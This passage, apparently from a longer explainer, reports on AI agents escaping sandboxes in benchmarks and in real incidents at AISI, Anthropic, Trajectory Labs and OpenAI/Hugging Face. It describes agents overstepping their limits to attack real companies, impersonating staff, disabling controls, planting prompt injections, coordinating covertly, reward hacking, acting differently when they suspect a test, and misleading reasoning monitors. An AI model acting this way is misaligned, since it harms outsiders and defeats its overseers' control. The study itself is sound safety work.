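The researchers also ran the tasks with a hint that named the weakness, to separate skill at finding a weakness from skill at exploiting it. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.5 doubled its success rate on the hard tasks and needed far fewer tokens. GPT-5 worked faster at first but improved little overall. Marchand and colleagues speculate that GPT-5 learns things about its surroundings during the search that help it later, and that a hint may end the search too soon. Information about the host clearly helps a model like Opus 4.5, and the version numbers that OpenClaw collected in AISI's earlier experiment could narrow the search in a similar way.

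### Four unintended routes

Two of the four unplanned routes to the secret text relied on the VM's default logins, and one relied on an unintended eBPF bug. One of the models that used a default login had learned in training that the default key was public and where to find it.

Claude Opus 4.5 found the remaining route in a task about eBPF. It recognised that the task's old kernel also had a well-known memory flaw and exploited that instead, even though the researchers had left a ready-made program for the intended flaw within its reach.

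The researchers closed all four routes and now check the transcripts of successful runs for others. Two of the routes existed because the tasks needed very old kernels, which a well-maintained host wouldn't have. The default logins are more worrying, since any team could make that mistake, and this team made it while studying escapes.

### Newer models with larger budgets

Marchand and colleagues later tested five newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and escaped in 76 of its 90 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each of six models escaped, using the updated paper's counts.

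| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
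| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The newer models did better, but they also had far more tokens, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the higher token limit. The comparison is fairer among the four models that had the higher limit, and Mythos Preview clearly leads that group.

Level 4 was harder for the models than level 5. The experts had estimated how long a person would need, which may not reliably predict how difficult a task is for a model. Both level 4 tasks involve orchestration, while two of the three level 5 tasks involve old kernel flaws with working attacks that have long been public. The models' training data may have included descriptions of those attacks.

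The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, typically about a sixth of the way through the run, which left the model without a working environment. It also crashed in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4-Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. In most cases the container or its management software stopped working, but in others the whole VM stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel.

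Because of these crashes, the 84% may understate what Mythos Preview can do. None of its 90 runs ended with the model out of tokens and still inside a working container. A real operator might notice a crash and investigate, but if the container shared a kernel with other work on the host, a failed attack on the kernel could crash that work too.

The paper gives the overall score for Claude Opus 4.5 as 49%, 52% and 56% in different places. The updated results contain 44 successful runs, which is 49% of the 90 runs planned and 52% of the 84 runs that the updated table counts. The 56% appears to be the share of tasks that the model solved at least once (10 of 18). A fair comparison between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is therefore either 52% against 84% for runs, or 56% against 100% for tasks.

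The results for level 5 also conflict. The paper's text reports no successes at that level in the first round, but the updated table shows two successes in five runs for Opus 4.5 on the eBPF task. The model had found its unintended route on that task, so the text and the table may have counted such runs differently.

### What five failures can rule out

A score of zero in five attempts is not enough to establish that a model can't do a task. If the model's chance of escaping is *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all five is (1 − *p*)⁵.

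To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with five failures, a statistician can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A model that escapes 45% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of failing all five attempts, so five failures put a one-sided 95% upper bound of 45% on the escape rate. Marchand and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives an upper bound of 43%.

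On its weakest task, for example, Mythos Preview succeeded once in five attempts. If its true success rate on that task is 20%, it would fail all five attempts in about a third of repeat tests, which would lower the number of tasks solved from 18 to 17.

More attempts narrow the range only slowly. Ten failures in ten attempts still allow a success rate of up to 26%. Testers need 59 attempts without a success to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. At $1 each, 299 attempts at one task would be affordable, but the cost would grow quickly over 18 tasks or with a budget of 100 million tokens.

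A low success rate also matters more when an agent can try repeatedly. An agent with a 5% chance of escaping per attempt would have a 92% chance of escaping at least once in 50 independent attempts. An operator can reduce this risk without strengthening the container by stopping a run after the first suspicious action.

These bounds apply only to the same model attempting the same task with the same tools and budget. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench were fairly simple, with no web search and no memory between runs, so a better-equipped agent might do much better.

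### Conditions the benchmark leaves out

The researchers deliberately put a way out in every SandboxEscapeBench container. An operator who had installed security updates and checked the configuration would have removed these particular weaknesses, and monitoring software might have caught the agent while it was exploring. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as the likelihood that an agent would escape from a defended system.

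The benchmark also doesn't require a model to discover a new flaw. In the first round, every successful escape used a publicly known weakness. Marchand and colleagues concluded that up-to-date, correctly configured containers were still appropriate for models at the time, but they also advised developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. These positions are compatible because few developers can be certain their configuration is correct.

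The more reassuring of these conclusions may not last. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Darya Kaviani expects models to keep finding previously unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems. AISI keeps a private set of escape tests for its own evaluations, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

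Finally, the models were instructed to escape and given permission to do so, so the results measure ability. An agent with the same ability might never try to leave its sandbox during ordinary work, or might try whenever a barrier got in its way. Finding out requires a test in which escape is easy but nobody suggests it.

### Anthropic's Siren test

Anthropic published such a test, called Siren, on 24 November 2026. Its researchers Oscar O'Rahilly and Kaviani built 26 sandboxes and used them in more than 1,700 scenarios. They ranged from light restrictions on a process to Docker and gVisor containers and small VMs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*). Each sandbox had an easy-to-find misconfiguration or publicly known flaw, so that the result would depend more on whether the model chose to escape than on its skill. Each also ran inside a second sandbox with no internet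 connection.

In each scenario, Claude receives a routine system administration task. Something useful lies outside the sandbox, such as a file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Claude cannot finish some tasks from inside the sandbox. The text around a task may urge Claude to search thoroughly or stress that the work is urgent, but it never allows Claude to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write these texts, and AI judges removed any that were unrealistic or gave permission to leave.

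The researchers distinguished between looking outside the sandbox, using what was there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would permit, which they call "misaligned use". The four most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%. That rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

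Some press reports present the 0.6–1.6% as the rate of attempted escapes, but it covers only clear misuse. The higher figure also matters to an operator who depends on the boundary. Looking outside is often harmless, but in at least a fifth of scenarios the model went past the boundary, or tried to, without permission.

In a typical case of misuse, the model reads a credential it finds outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, treating the task as permission. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers see this as putting the task before security. This behavior is closer to the July 2026 incident at AISI, which AISI attributed to persistence, than to a plan to break free.

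Anthropic can't fully explain why the newer models did better. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but according to Infobae, it says this is not enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The four recent models raised this possibility in their reasoning in 43–67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The models that suspected a test more often also showed less misuse, but the researchers don't know whether the suspicion caused the caution or training caused both.

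O'Rahilly has offered some evidence against the more worrying explanation. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), he said that in other experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes followed restrictions better when it thought a situation was real. If that holds for Siren, the test would overstate misuse rather than understate it. The researchers never placed the models in a real situation for comparison, so Siren can't show which explanation is right.

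When Anthropic described the sandbox in the model's instructions and added six rules, the models went outside it 68–96% less often. The rules include bans on reading the host's files outside the workspace and on using credentials unrelated to the task, and an instruction to stop and report when the model lacks access it needs. With the rules in place, the recent models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter, according to Clubic.

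Giving the model a tool to report flaws in its sandbox also reduced departures, by 7 to 33 percentage points. The tool may work because it gives an agent that can't finish its task something legitimate to do with a flaw it has found.

Anthropic also replayed cases of misaligned use with the reviewing model from Claude Code's auto mode. According to Cross, the model blocked the first command that read or fetched forbidden material in 96–100% of these cases. This is much better than Anthropic's earlier result, in which auto mode missed about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But Anthropic had used Siren to adjust auto mode, so the replays may overstate its performance, and it might miss more in situations unlike those in Siren.

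Siren's rates don't estimate how often Claude leaves its sandbox in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to encourage breakouts, weakened every sandbox and switched off the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Real tasks will usually do less to encourage breakouts, but a company runs far more than 1,700 tasks. Anthropic tells customers in the documentation for its managed agents not to count the model's behaviour as a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

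### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation

In a report published on 28 September 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, instead of attacking each of them directly. The targets in the test were all simulated, and they included volunteers who maintain open-source software, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains.

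AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Unlike Siren, this comparison doesn't separate inclination from ability very well. An earlier model could have been just as willing to attack an unauthorised target but had a lower rate because it was less able to see how. The attacks still matter to an operator deciding how much network access to allow, whatever caused them.

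By contrast, OpenAI writes in its safety overview for Astra that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket reports that in one OpenAI simulation covering 54,218 tasks, the company's system flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard.

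Both results can be correct because they come from different conditions. OpenAI counted serious violations over many tasks and found that they were rare for both models. AISI tested one kind of attack in a simulation where that attack was possible. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

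Overall averages can also hide a change in the kind of violation. According to Socket, Astra received fewer flags than Sol in total but more for searching for credentials. This shift is a concern for sandboxing because an agent that finds a credential inside the sandbox can use it to access systems that the container, the VM and the allowlist were supposed to keep out of its reach.

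## Incidents in which network access was granted or left open

AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra used invented targets. In another test two months earlier, AISI had deliberately given agents access to the public internet, and they had acted against real people and organisations. That same month, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during tests it had believed were offline.

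### AISI's cyber range test

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking ability, with one it already used. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. Each agent worked in a VM that separated it from AISI's other systems. The VM had internet access, partly so the agent could download tools. The models' cyber classifiers were off.

Agents took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. The other five models stayed within the exercise in all 44 of their runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it had left behind.

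That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change on GitHub, and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also messaged people directly to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. Elsewhere, it attempted prompt injection by leaving hidden instructions for any AI system that might read them.

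One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files. Running each agent in its own VM could not prevent this, because the agents could all reach the same public website.

The most serious attempts failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public whom the agent had targeted suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which protected them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

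### How AISI explains the behaviour

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence, but it also found errors in its own task prompts. In a number of runs, such an error led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. AISI suspects that models turn to more transgressive methods when a task looks nearly impossible. The faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted against outsiders.

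AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, would need such an instruction.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

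The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, because AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself. The behaviour might have continued for longer if the agent had used a less conspicuous route.

AISI does not call this an escape because the VM's isolation held. It found no sign that any agent had tried to break out of the VM or attack AISI's own systems. This is a fair description of the boundary, but the maintainer was outside it and had not agreed to take part.

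AISI's cyber ranges will now have the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff will have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and a monitor that can block actions during a run. It is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

### Anthropic's tests with an unnoticed connection

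AISI intended its agents to have the access they had, but in the cases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the connection existed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of which was hit in four of the runs.

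All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. In the prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the live internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular but doesn't explain what each side had assumed.

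The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden text. Anthropic had described the environment incorrectly and had given no rule that would still apply if the description was wrong.

In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in all four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records.

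Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI because a document in its exercise suggested that the fictional company would install a package of that name. It needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for money to pay for a phone number before it found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

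The third was an unnamed model that Anthropic uses for internal research. It could not reach its fictional target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's application. Late in the run, it concluded that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

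### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found a fourth incident among them in August while collecting material for METR, and the company disclosed it on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* (2026).

The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address already in use, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but the environment had no working way for it to do so. It then looked for other routes, found a stranger's machine on the internet, gained administrator access and viewed one person's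 personal information. It might not have done so if it had been able to quit.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring about the scale of the problem, although it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct in the transcripts of others.

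### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

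Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model probing its sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. When it checked recent internal evaluations, it found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

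Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to let the sandbox connect, by default, only to the model's own interface. The access keys should stay outside the sandbox, and testers should verify both conditions before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the challenge is solvable and run a live monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise.

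One of the practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and a model may then conclude that anything it can reach is part of the simulation. An instruction still applies after such a mistake. The instruction is easy to add, but it works only if the model obeys it, so Anthropic requires it alongside the network restrictions.

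### Google, Meta and the question of shared infrastructure

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems on separate occasions earlier in 2026, according to *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the incidents on 18 September. Geller attributes them to the same defects in testing environments that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

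The evidence for a common source is clear only for Anthropic's four incidents, because Irregular built all of those evaluations. AISI's incident had a separate origin, since AISI ran the test in its own research environment and opened the connection on purpose. Google's and Meta's incidents were described as involving the same kind of defect, but that does not establish that their models ran on the same machines as Anthropic's.

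If one supplier's environments caused several companies' incidents, correcting those environments would remove much of the risk. But if the companies made the same mistake independently, each has to check its own tests, as Anthropic urged other developers to do in July.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would do unauthorised things when they faced an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Unlike the tests at AISI and Anthropic, this one did not ask models to hack anything.

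TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs repeatedly ordered the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs had left on the protections built into Google's service. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some of them in the names of real employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had placed on the site. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events in October, confirms that the agents impersonated staff, and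 states that they accessed no private data.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. Trajectory Labs redirected the site's name to the copy, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and connected to the real server by its numerical address. Blocking the addresses they had used worked only until an agent found another. Trajectory Labs then used a proxy to stop direct connections, but an agent fetched public pages from the real site through an outside service that reads web pages for users.

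On 23 October the agents got past barriers meant to stop them, so these events were escapes, unlike those of three days earlier. As in AISI's OpenClaw experiment, the agents could still use another route through the network.

The agents also used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other about weaknesses and methods of attack. One agent, working on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, obtained credentials and finished the task with a technique that another agent had posted in the store.

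From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to more experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy and impersonated staff again. Trajectory Labs also ran agents with no network connection and a fake control that appeared to block one. The agents disabled the fake control in all three completed runs. Nothing got out because there was no connection, but the agents behaved as they had before.

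Trajectory Labs has admitted that it lacked Epoch AI's permission for the first tests and had too few safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It now recommends strict isolation for tests like these, even if they are unrelated to cybersecurity. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

### An Australian government website

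In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a public security service that scans web addresses for its users. They concluded that AI agents had been using the service as a relay to get round restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026, months before the Trajectory Labs experiment.

The researchers also found three attempts to hack organisations that publish data. The targets were the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA in May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, on 20–21 June. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity on the scanning service to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. This link does not show that OpenAI's agents made the Australian attempt. Outsiders can see from a scanner's records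 which addresses an agent requested, but not the agent's instructions or the limits its operator had set.

### Who noticed, and how late

The table covers the incidents where the operators' settings are at least partly known. The delay is the time from the start of the behaviour until somebody noticed it.

| Incident | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
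| AISI, July 2026 | VM with open internet | As intended | AISI's security monitoring | About three days |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April 2026 onwards | No internet | Open internet | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | No internet | Open internet | Anthropic, collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Trajectory Labs, 20 October 2026 | Not reported | Live website within reach | Epoch AI during the activity; Trajectory Labs from transcripts | By the next morning at the latest |
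| Trajectory Labs, 23 October 2026 | Local copy of the website | Live website still within reach | Not reported | Not reported |

The longest delays occurred in tests that everyone believed were offline. A team may see no reason to monitor a connection it doesn't know exists, unlike one it opened deliberately. Briefly trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run would probably have exposed the fault in Anthropic's tests.

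AISI and Anthropic have both asked METR for an independent review. AISI was still settling the scope when it published its account. Anthropic has signed an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic staff share confidential information with it. Two METR publications from the same autumn are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. The other is METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which is separate from the probe of the hacking incidents according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The accounts of the AISI and Anthropic incidents here therefore come mostly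 from the organisations that ran the tests.

### Configuration or conduct

Press reports tended to describe the Anthropic incidents as breakouts. Nolan (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In July, Anthropic said instead that the models had used an open path and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation and asked them to attack something, and they did.

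There are good reasons for this view. None of Anthropic's four incidents would have happened without the open connection, nor would AISI's. The models kept to the goal they had been given and, in Anthropic's cases, did not try to hide what they had done. Such exercises also normally include realistic details, so looking real does not prove that a target is real.

By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn its first explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now sees two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

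The Mythos 5 case did the most to change Anthropic's view. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year as 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

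The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer statement of scope might well have protected the company. The internal research model stopped by itself, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic in July. But it continued the attack in most of the later reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

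The best evidence that a model's conduct matters separately from configuration comes from tests that changed only the model. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The comparison has a weakness, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

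Developers can also influence this conduct through training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. None of the company's public models that it tested misbehaved as badly. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed to the July incidents, but it has not found a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

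The AISI and Trajectory Labs cases are harder to blame on configuration alone. AISI's network worked as intended, and agents with the same open connection harmed nobody in 112 of the 122 runs. Faulty prompts contributed at AISI, as did an impossible task with orders never to give up at Trajectory Labs, but neither organisation told its agents to impersonate people. Anthropic believes the usual safeguards, which were off in both its tests and AISI's, would have blocked the incidents in its own tests. Trajectory Labs had left Google's built-in protections on, and its agents still impersonated people.

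The cause of an agent's intrusion may make little difference to the organisation affected. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate.

The configuration view is right that operators should first close unneeded connections, which they can do the same day and which protects outsiders whether the model is confused, reckless or hostile. But it doesn't fully explain the incidents, because agents with the same access behaved very differently, and useful agents will often need some access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack similarly expect that better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

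A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. AISI's alert in July had come from network traffic, which looked the same regardless of the agent's reasoning.

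## Incidents in which agents broke through the boundary

In 2024 OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise whose target was a program in another container, but a fault kept that container from starting. The model explored the network and found that the Docker daemon on the host accepted its requests. It tried and failed to repair the target, then used the daemon to start a new copy that revealed the hidden text it needed. The *o1 System Card* (2024) described this as benign troubleshooting but also noted an element of power seeking, because the model gained access to more of the system once its goal proved impossible.

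The o1 model relied on a configuration error and affected nothing outside the test. Less than two years later, other OpenAI models faced impossible tasks in a better-guarded sandbox. They escaped through previously unknown software flaws and then broke into another company's systems.

### The sandbox OpenAI intended

That company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack happened in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers.

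OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the intended sandbox. Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and Python, and separate controls limited what the container could reach over the network. The containers got software packages through Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally.

Artifactory had its own internet connection, and many runs shared a login for it. An agent that misused this service could therefore reach both the internet and other agents.

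### Notes in the package service

The misuse began during training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but it did write a file to the service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The shared login let them write to the service, so they didn't need a software flaw.

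By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to contact outside websites. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. That model could benefit from the messages that earlier models had left, and it appears to be the unreleased research model that later led the attack.

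OpenAI trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

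On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator powers over Artifactory. Their heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The repairs worked for about a day. On 8 July agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and found a new way to leave messages there. On 9 July two agents separately escaped their test containers and gained root access to the surrounding VM. One of them tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. It then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory.

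Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's systems. Modal said its own platform's isolation held.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials. Another agent soon got a server to run its commands. Within 13 hours the agents had gone from running code in one container to having administrator access in several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

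*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also held credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal chat, so they could have done much more harm.

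### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines instead. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

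OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

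The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI itself. At 14:43 the agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over its host machine. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

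The kernel flaw was recent, so even a careful operator might not yet have patched it. It is a real-world example of the shared-kernel weakness that SandboxEscapeBench tests. OpenAI describes no case in which an agent broke through a hypervisor.

### Runs that were not independent

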